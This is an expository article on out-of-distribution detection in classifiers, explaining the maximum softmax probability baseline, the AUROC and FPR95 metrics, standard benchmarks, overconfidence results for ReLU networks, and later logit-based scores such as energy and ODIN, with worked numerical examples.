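# Maximum softmax probability as a baseline for out-of-distribution detection

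## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one will label it as some kind of food.

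Out-of-distribution detectors are usually compared with a very simple baseline, which treats an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest class probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. Hundreds of papers on the problem have followed. Whether their detectors improve on the baseline depends a good deal on what counts as unfamiliar and how performance is measured.

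### From logits to probabilities

Take a classifier with three classes: dog, car and truck. For each photograph the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Suppose a clear picture of a dog gives logits of 4 for dog, 2 for car and 1 for truck. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, their total is 64.7, and the probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest one, dog.

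Suppose the same classifier is given an image of a cat. It has no "none of these" class and its three probabilities must still sum to one, so it labels the cat as a dog, a car or a truck. If the logits for dog, car and truck are 2, 0.5 and 0, it assigns dog a probability of 0.74.

Hendrycks and Gimpel explain why softmax seldom gives each of the three classes a probability of one third when a picture belongs to none of them. The exponential grows so fast that a small addition to one logit changes the probabilities a lot. Raising the dog logit in the first example from 4 to 5 lifts the probability of dog from 0.84 to 0.94. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so the output doesn't show how large the logits were overall.

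### Why safety researchers took up the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), a joint paper by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including robustness to "distributional change". Olah (2016) announced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* as an attempt to tie a mostly hypothetical debate to real machine-learning research. The problem of unfamiliar inputs suited that purpose well, because anyone with a classifier and a second set of images could run an experiment.

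*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns of silent failure, in which a model performs worse on new data but its confidence does not drop. It describes a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap, and a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody passes the case to a human. Automated safety checks that rely on trained models can fail the same way. The paper calls for a model that often does well on new data and "knows when it is performing badly". It also points out that detection does not settle what the model should do next, since there may be no time to ask a human for help. Hendrycks and Gimpel cite the paper among their reasons for studying detection.

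### Which changes count as unfamiliar

Machine learning usually assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. This is called the closed-world assumption. Inputs for which it holds are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction can be hard to apply to particular pictures, such as three that the dog-and-vehicle classifier might receive: a blurred photograph of a dog, a sharp photograph of a cat, and a close-up of woven cloth.

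The blurred dog shows covariate shift, in which inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this as a change between training and test in the distribution of images, $P(x)$, while the distribution of labels given an image, $P(y|x)$, stays fixed. The cat shows semantic shift, in which test inputs belong to classes absent from training. The cloth also shows semantic shift, and it looks nothing like a photograph of a dog or a truck.

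Researchers call unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data near-OOD and those that plainly differ from it far-OOD, so the cat is near-OOD and the cloth is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of a shared benchmark and code library, separates the two by type of shift. Its near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, while its far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. One extreme is a driving system encountering its first bicycle, and the other is the same system working at night. Pure cases are hard to find, because images of new classes tend to look different in other ways too. Cat pictures, for example, will usually differ from dog pictures in their backgrounds and the cameras used.

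*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) argues that a detector should flag a change in what the object is, but not blur or a change of camera or image compression. Most later work agrees and aims to detect the first kind of change, called semantic shift. But *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found no consensus on how to treat images with the second kind, called covariate shift. Some papers left these images out of their tests, and others counted them as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes adding them to the test as a separate group that the detector should accept. In its chest X-ray benchmark, COVID-19 images from other hospitals or machines still count as in-distribution (ID), X-rays of bones are near-OOD, and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

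There is also a good case for the opposite policy in medical imaging. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues lists it among the high-risk uses in which a model may have to reject any input that departs at all from its training data. An X-ray from an unfamiliar machine is therefore ID under one policy and OOD under the other. The right label depends on what the people deploying the model want it to handle, and can't be determined from the image alone. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes that detectors report more than a yes or no, because risks and remedies differ even among shifts of the same kind.

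### From a score to a detector

Nearly every detector combines a scoring function $S(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$. The function gives each input a number, higher for more familiar inputs. The detector accepts the input if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise rejects it, perhaps handing it to a person. Some papers reverse the sign so that a high score means unfamiliar, which only flips the inequality.

One example of a score is the largest softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. The clear dog above got 0.84 and the cat 0.74, so a threshold of 0.80 accepts the dog and rejects the cat. Suppose the blurred dog gets 0.70. The same threshold rejects it, which is a false alarm if the policy is to tolerate blur. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 accepts the blurred dog but also accepts the cat. No threshold gets all three right, because the cat scores higher than the blurred dog.

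A post-hoc detector computes its score from a classifier that has already been trained, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that retraining a model in commercial use can cost too much, and a post-hoc score can in principle be added to many kinds of network. Inputs that the detector accepts can keep the label the classifier would have given them anyway. Other methods change the training itself, in some cases by adding outlier images for the network to learn from.

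Rejecting unfamiliar classes is a different task from failure detection, which flags inputs that the classifier gets wrong for any reason. Failure detection has its own measures, such as AURC, the error rate on accepted inputs averaged over all acceptance thresholds.

### AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 990 of 1,000 test images are familiar, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate but detects none of the 10 unfamiliar ones. Choosing a single threshold also means choosing how many false alarms to tolerate, and that choice may differ between papers.

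The field's main measure, AUROC, avoids both difficulties. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. *In or Out?* (2023) specifies that ties count as half.

Suppose three ID images score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD images score 0.80 and 0.50. There are six ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than both OOD images, while the one at 0.60 scores higher than only the OOD image at 0.50. The ID image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

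AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and computing this area gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls. In the example, two-thirds of the ID images are accepted first, then one OOD image, then the last ID image, and then the second OOD image. The area under the curve is therefore (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 5/6.

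Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale for AUROC, which they call debatable, where 80% to 90% is "good" and 90% or more is "excellent". One reason for caution is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing a score from 0.95 to 0.9999 has no effect if the order stays the same. AUROC also doesn't change if OOD images become a thousand times rarer, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how common each class is.

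### FPR95 and the choice of the positive class

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and the other common measure, FPR95, describes performance at one. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on whether the positive class is the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution examples.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID images as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also pass. The first OpenOOD benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, uses the same convention. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD images as the positive class. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly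 flagged as OOD.

The five scores from the AUROC example show the difference. With so few images, catching 95% of a group means catching all of it.

| | ID counted as positive | OOD counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold must do | Accept all three ID images | Flag both OOD images |
| Where it falls | At 0.60 | Just above 0.80 |
| What FPR95 counts | OOD images accepted: 1 of 2 | ID images flagged: 1 of 3 |
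| FPR95 | 50% | 33% |
| AUROC | 83% | 83% |

Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores does not change AUROC, because every pair stays in the same order. It does change FPR95, so FPR95 figures from the first OpenOOD benchmark and v1.5 are not comparable, even for the same detector and images. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the older convention, which counts ID as positive.

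Even under a single convention, AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions. Liang and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested the baseline against cropped pictures from another collection. The baseline's AUROC was 95.3%, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that it accepted more than a third of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. Their own detector, ODIN, raised AUROC by less than four points, to 99.1%, and cut FPR95 by a factor of about eight, to 4.3%.

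AUROC and FPR95 can even rank the difficulty of two tests in opposite orders. For a network trained on a hundred classes, the baseline's AUROC in the same study was 81.8% against random noise and 70.4% against shrunken photographs, so noise looks easier to detect. But its FPR95, where lower is better, was 95.4% for noise and 82.2% for the photographs, so noise looks harder. AUROC averages over every threshold, while FPR95 under this convention is the share of OOD images that score above a single threshold, the one that 95% of ID images exceed.

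Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of ID inputs. Its FPR95 of 5% would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. But if one input in a thousand is OOD, the detector raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 inputs. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) call for detectors with high recall and few false alarms because operators who hear too many alarms start to ignore them.

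### The standard image sets

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour pictures, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

The unfamiliar images come from other collections. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (shrunken ImageNet photographs) as near-OOD, and images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, because a detector that correctly accepted a picture of a dog in the OOD set would be marked wrong.

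ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, which makes it hard to say what resembles the training data, so Zhang and colleagues divided the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well existing detectors did on them. The near group contains the two difficult sets, SSB-hard, drawn from 980 further ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group includes the nature photographs of iNaturalist and the varied pictures of OpenImage-O, though Yang and colleagues had left both out of their far group a year earlier. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows the difficulty-based split. Lower scores on near-OOD images are therefore partly a result of the grouping on ImageNet, whereas on CIFAR they are a finding.

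## The maximum softmax probability and the 2017 experiments

The usual name for Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If the classifier gives an input $x$ the probabilities $p_1(x), \dots, p_K(x)$ for its $K$ classes, then

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

The score can't exceed 1, and it can't fall below $1/K$, its value when all classes are equally probable. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives the same score in terms of logits:

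$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

where $k$ is the class with the largest logit. Only the lead of the top logit over the others matters. Suppose the classifier of dogs, cars and trucks gives one photograph the logits 8, 2 and 1. The leads are 6 and 7, and the MSP is 0.997. A second photograph gets 2, 1.5 and 1, so the leads are only 0.5 and 1, and the MSP is 0.51. A threshold of 0.8 accepts the first photograph and rejects the second.

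*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already used the rule of putting a threshold on softmax probability. It found that this helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", pictures that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels confidently. Hendrycks and Gimpel's contribution was to test this rule on many tasks with fixed measures, so that other researchers had something to compare against.

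### Poor confidence, useful ranking

In one experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it images of random Gaussian noise. The average MSP was 91%, which, taken at face value, means 91% confidence that an image of noise shows a particular digit.

But AUROC on the same test was 90%, because real digits tend to score even higher than the static. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured an average MSP of 99.1% on real digits for another digit classifier. A detector can use the gap between 91% and 99%, even though both look close to certainty.

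The paper's central distinction is between calibration and ranking. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often it is right, so it labels 80% of the inputs with an MSP of 0.8 correctly. Ranking requires much less, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would ruin good calibration but would not change their order or the AUROC.

The MSP therefore has no natural cut-off. An operator who rejected everything below 50% would accept most of the static. The right threshold depends on how familiar inputs score, so the operator has to find it separately for each classifier. Average scores can't be compared between classifiers either. Photographs of scenes got an average MSP of 72% from a CIFAR-10 classifier, and newsgroup posts on unfamiliar subjects got 65% from a text classifier. The posts were much harder to detect despite their lower average,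 with an AUROC of 75% against 95% for the scenes.

Newer classifiers may give more reliable probabilities than those of 2017. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that overconfidence is common but recent models, especially those that don't use convolutions, are among the best calibrated. A classifier that is well calibrated on digits could still give static a high score, since static has no correct label to compare the probability with.

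### The tests on images, text and speech

In each test for unfamiliar inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel train a classifier, treat its ordinary test set as familiar, and add inputs from another source or from classes that they left out of training. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Average MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
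| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Characters in printed typefaces (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 47% | 95% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
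| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech (TIMIT) | The same speech with street noise | 52% | 100% |
| English speech (TIMIT) | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The score beats chance in every test, but by very different margins. Its worst result, 61%, comes from a network trained to label parts of speech in newswire and tested on weblogs. Weblogs are close in style to newswire, and Hendrycks and Gimpel mark them as "atypically close to the training distribution". Resemblance to the training data doesn't explain every result, though. For a network trained on handwritten digits, handwritten characters were easier to detect than printed ones, even though they look more like the digits.

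The table also mixes covariate shift with semantic shift. A noun in a tweet is still a noun, and a product review is still positive or negative, so in those tests the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. A post from a newsgroup left out of training belongs to none of them.

In the speech experiments, the recogniser predicts a sequence of sounds, and most of the time it outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence. These confident blanks would have hidden any difference between familiar and unfamiliar audio, so Hendrycks and Gimpel removed the blank's logit before applying softmax.

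### Catching the classifier's own mistakes

The paper gives equal attention to a second task, separating a classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones. On this task, MSP had an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The AUROC fell as the classifiers' error rates rose, from 1.7% on MNIST to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 20.7% on CIFAR-100.

The precision-recall results were weaker. With mistakes as the positive class, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) on MNIST was only 48%. A random detector would score 1.7%, but because mistakes are so rare, a large share of the alarms would still be false. The MSP was again misleading when read as the chance of being correct, since misclassified digits had an average MSP of 86%.

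There is a theoretical reason for MSP to do well at this task. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) proves that if each input's MSP equals the true probability that the classifier's answer is correct, then no other score ranks right and wrong answers better. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives a similar proof. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that in practice, many later detectors that beat MSP at detecting unfamiliar inputs are worse than MSP at telling right answers from wrong ones.

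These proofs don't extend to unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty treat being uncertain as being out-of-distribution, though the two are different. Even a well-calibrated classifier may give a low MSP to a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a car, though both objects are familiar, and a high MSP to an unfamiliar cat that looks a lot like a dog.

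### A second detector, based on reconstruction

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector intended to beat their own baseline. They trained the classifier together with a decoder, an extra branch that reconstructs the input from the network's internal features. They then froze both parts, computed the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, and passed these to more layers, called the "abnormality module". They trained this module on clean and deliberately corrupted examples. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how normal the input is.

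On speech, the module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% over eight kinds of background noise and a set of Chinese recordings. The largest gains were on noises where MSP had done badly. AUROC rose from 68% to 95% on restaurant noise and from 70% to 98% on car noise. On MNIST, the average over five tests rose from 93% to 100%.

The module's speech experiment used a different network from the one in the table above, where MSP detects street noise almost perfectly. The table's network was recurrent, and the noise more than doubled its errors. The module's experiment used a plain fully connected network, whose error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4% on distorted speech. The noise hardly affected this network's answers or probabilities, so MSP had little to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel consider it useful to flag such inputs anyway, but someone who wants a detector to tolerate harmless noise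 would count these flags as false alarms.

Unlike MSP, the module also needs a decoder and corrupted examples. For speech, the training corruptions were synthetic hisses and rumbles, unlike the recorded noises in the test. For digits, the training corruptions included added Gaussian noise, and one of the five tests consisted of pure Gaussian noise, so the result on that test is less surprising than the perfect score on printed characters.

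Hendrycks and Gimpel claim only that the module outperforms MSP on some tasks, and they present this result as evidence of room for improvement. They call MSP a baseline "which we hope future research surpasses" and suggest several directions, such as checking whether an input lies unusually far from other examples of its predicted class. Later scores use internal features for this kind of check or work directly on the logits. One such logit score is the largest logit, which *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends as the new baseline for problems with many classes.

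Hendrycks and Gimpel also recommended testing any successor to MSP on a variety of tasks and architectures, including text, since results from vision alone may not transfer. They advised researchers to report the underlying classifier's accuracy along with AUROC and AUPR. They added that researchers need not copy the 2017 figures for comparison, because MSP can be computed on their own classifiers.

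### Why unfamiliar images tend to score lower

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why classifiers often give low probabilities to unfamiliar images, even though ordinary training doesn't teach them to. They note that softmax confidence typically reaches an AUROC between 75% and 99%, and that methods designed to measure uncertainty usually add only one to five points.

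Their explanation begins with the network's last hidden layer. It turns the image into a list of numbers $h$, called features, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Every class has its own list of weights $w_i$, and leaving aside a small constant, its logit is

$$z_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the features and the weights. An unfamiliar image can therefore lower the MSP in two ways. It may contain few of the learned patterns, which makes $\lVert h \rVert$ small and shrinks all the logits together. Halving the logits 8, 2 and 1 lowers the MSP from 0.997 to 0.93, and halving them again lowers it to 0.72. Or the image may contain learned patterns in an unusual mixture, say a fur-like texture and a wheel-like curve. The dog and car logits then rise together, and neither has much of a lead.

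Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the final-layer weights affects detection. They trained small networks on three classes of digit with these weights fixed in various arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but AUROC was high only when the weights of the three classes pointed in evenly spread directions or when the network learned them. In another experiment, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns and collected the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These were noisy, but all had features resembling those of digits.

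In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) reach a similar view from different evidence. They trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the six known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images from the four new classes strongly activated only about 6. They conclude that such detectors mainly register the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of anything new.

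If Dietterich and Guyer are right, a familiar object that is partly hidden should look unfamiliar. When they blurred the known objects in a set of photographs, the AUROC of the largest logit fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. They also expect a new object to go unnoticed next to a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features. Classifiers confidently mistake new classes for familiar ones when the two share many features, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". This probably helps explain why MSP did worse in Dietterich and Guyer's tests, which drew the new classes from the same collection as the old. Its AUROC was 88% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95% and 91% in the 2017 experiments that used scenes as the new images, although the networks also differed.

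Unfamiliar images do not always produce weaker features. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes a detector whose designers found that unknown images had larger features than known ones in large-scale data. Even when unfamiliar images do produce weaker features, MSP does not make full use of this signal. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that applying softmax noticeably weakened detection because it removes information about feature size.

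### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that MSP must fail on some inputs for a large family of networks, those built with ReLU. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

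The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on the logit of class $i$ is $\alpha \, v_i \cdot x + a_i$, where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are fixed. The lead of the top class $k$ over another class $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha \,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

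which grows without limit as $\alpha$ does. Every exponential in the second formula for MSP then shrinks to zero, and the MSP approaches 1. Take the hesitant photograph with logits 2, 1.5 and 1, and ignore the constants. Multiplying the input by ten gives logits of 20, 15 and 10, and the MSP rises from 0.51 to 0.993.

The theorem holds for almost every direction in the input space. It requires only that no two classes have identical weights $v_i$ within a region, a condition that a trained network is very unlikely to violate. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only slows the growth. *Know Your Limits* (2020) shows a related problem with other widely used measures of uncertainty: on ReLU classifiers, they settle at a fixed level far from the data.

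Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose features fade with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from those examples, so softmax alone does not cause the overconfidence. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a separate discriminator to a ReLU classifier and proves that the combination avoids the overconfidence. Its experiments found no loss of accuracy.

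### What the theorem means for real images

Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be multiplied by ever larger factors and remain an image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images. Their ordinary ReLU networks separated real image datasets fairly well. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 95% on the CIFAR-10 test set and 80% on photographs of house numbers, and its AUROC for separating the two was 85%. A network trained on digits had an AUROC of 97% against pictures of clothing.

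However, a network can also be extremely confident on images within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the MSP reached 99.9%. For the CIFAR-10 network this took a median factor of 8.1, which pushed most of the images outside the valid range. When they forced the pixel values back into range, 99.9% of the images still had an MSP above 95%. They also searched the neighbourhood of noise images for the versions with the highest confidence. The AUROC for separating these from real photographs was 3.5%, meaning that the CIFAR-10 network nearly always gave the noise a higher MSP. An attacker could construct such images, though a camera is unlikely to produce them by accident.

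On ordinary benchmark images, overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images seems to matter more as a cause of failure than overconfident extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five image collections in turn and tested each against the other four. A softmax-based score had an average AUROC of 88.4%. They then fitted a statistical model to the last layer's features. This model can reject an image that lies outside the training data even when softmax is confident about it, and it raised the average to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to overconfident extrapolation and ambiguity between the training classes, and the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect score to familiar and unfamiliar images that have the same last-layer features. The split depends on how good the fitted model is, but no score computed from the last layer can distinguish two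 images that have the same features there.

The theorem matters more directly for data without a natural upper limit. *Know Your Limits* cites a study of tabular medical data in which neural classifiers made predictions with high certainty over large regions far from the training data, even with methods designed to measure uncertainty.

The proof also doesn't strictly cover the image classifiers in the 2017 experiments, because they used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Similar behaviour is still possible. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small GELU network to compute $x^2$, and its output grew without limit on both sides of the training range. But they also cite work in which networks with high-dimensional inputs did the opposite, drifting towards one constant prediction as the inputs became less familiar. For a classifier trained on equally common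 classes, that prediction would give every class a nearly equal probability, so MSP would correctly be low.

Many modern networks also include layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that in infinitely wide networks a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. If the logits are bounded, the largest can't lead the others by an ever-growing amount, but the MSP can still be high. With three classes, for example, the MSP is 0.997 when the largest logit exceeds the other two by 6 and 7.

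## How the later detectors compute their scores

MSP depends only on how far the top logit leads the others. Most later detectors keep the trained classifier and use other information from its logits or from the features that produce them. A few change the training instead. Each detector's designers originally reported the gains below, using networks and test images they chose. Later comparisons under a common protocol often found smaller gains. The designers' FPR95 figures count ID images as the positive class.

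### What softmax discards

Suppose the classifier of dogs, cars and trucks receives a photograph of a pickup and a close-up of woven cloth. The pickup gets a logit of 10 for truck, 9 for car and 0 for dog. The cloth gets 4 for dog and 0 for the other two classes. The MSP is 0.73 for the pickup and 0.96 for the cloth, so it ranks the cloth as more familiar. The largest logit gives the opposite order, with 10 for the pickup and 4 for the cloth.

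The pickup matches two similar classes very well, so softmax splits the probability between them. The cloth matches one class rather poorly, but it matches every other class much worse. Softmax discards the difference in how strongly the pickup and the cloth match their best classes.

A short derivation shows exactly what goes missing. It uses the maximum logit score and the energy score:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

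If $k$ is the class with the largest logit, the MSP is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} = S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

| | Pickup | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 9, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 |
| Energy score | 10.31 | 4.04 |
| Maximum logit minus energy score | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| MSP | 0.73 | 0.96 |

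Taking a logarithm preserves order, so ranking images by MSP is the same as ranking them by this difference. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network gives an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

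The identity also limits the difference between the two logit scores. The MSP is at least $1/K$, so the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

Using the information that softmax discards can sometimes make detection worse. If the logits 10, 9 and 0 came from an unfamiliar tractor and the logits 4, 0 and 0 from a blurred dog, MSP would correctly give the dog the higher score, but the maximum logit would give it to the tractor. Experiments are needed to determine which case is more common.

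### Maximum logit

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, argues for the maximum logit on the grounds that many ImageNet classes look alike. An in-distribution photograph can get a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine, but its largest logit stays high even when several other classes have logits close to it.

The experiments fit this explanation. With a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of scene images in 365 classes. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap much less, the average rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

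The results behind these averages vary widely between test sets, though. Much of the gain on Places365 came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%. With the ImageNet network, MSP did better, 89% to 79%, on noise in which every pixel value is at one of two extremes.

The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give an image several labels at once, such as "person" and "bicycle". These classifiers don't use softmax, and applying it to their logits to compute an MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6% on a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

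### Energy score

The energy score uses every logit, but the largest ones mostly determine its value. Its name comes from physics. Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so familiar images have low energy, and then reverse the sign so that these images score higher.

They tested the energy score on six unfamiliar image collections with a Wide ResNet, which is in the same family as ResNet-50 but has wider layers. On CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with the energy score cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, the result in the paper's abstract, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On two of the six collections, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

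Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the energy score. They argue that it tracks the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such images are in the training distribution, because training raises the logit of the correct class. The argument is incomplete, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy score but not the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability. A network could therefore reach the same loss with almost any pattern of energy scores, so the case for the score rests mainly on experiments.

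### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers often use a mild temperature to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. In ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), Liang and colleagues use much higher temperatures, up to 1,000. At 1,000, the largest probability is 0.3346 for the pickup and 0.3342 for the cloth. These values are useless as probabilities, but the pickup now ranks above the cloth.

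The order changes because a high temperature gives more weight to the larger leads. At $T = 1$, the pickup's narrow lead over "car" determines its MSP almost entirely, and its lead of 10 over "dog" hardly matters. When $T$ is large, the exponentials are nearly straight lines, and the largest probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j (z_k - z_j) + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_j (z_k - z_j)^2}$$

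The squared term shrinks faster than the other term as $T$ grows, so eventually only the average lead affects the ranking. The pickup's leads are 1 and 10, which average 5.5, while the cloth's leads are both 4.

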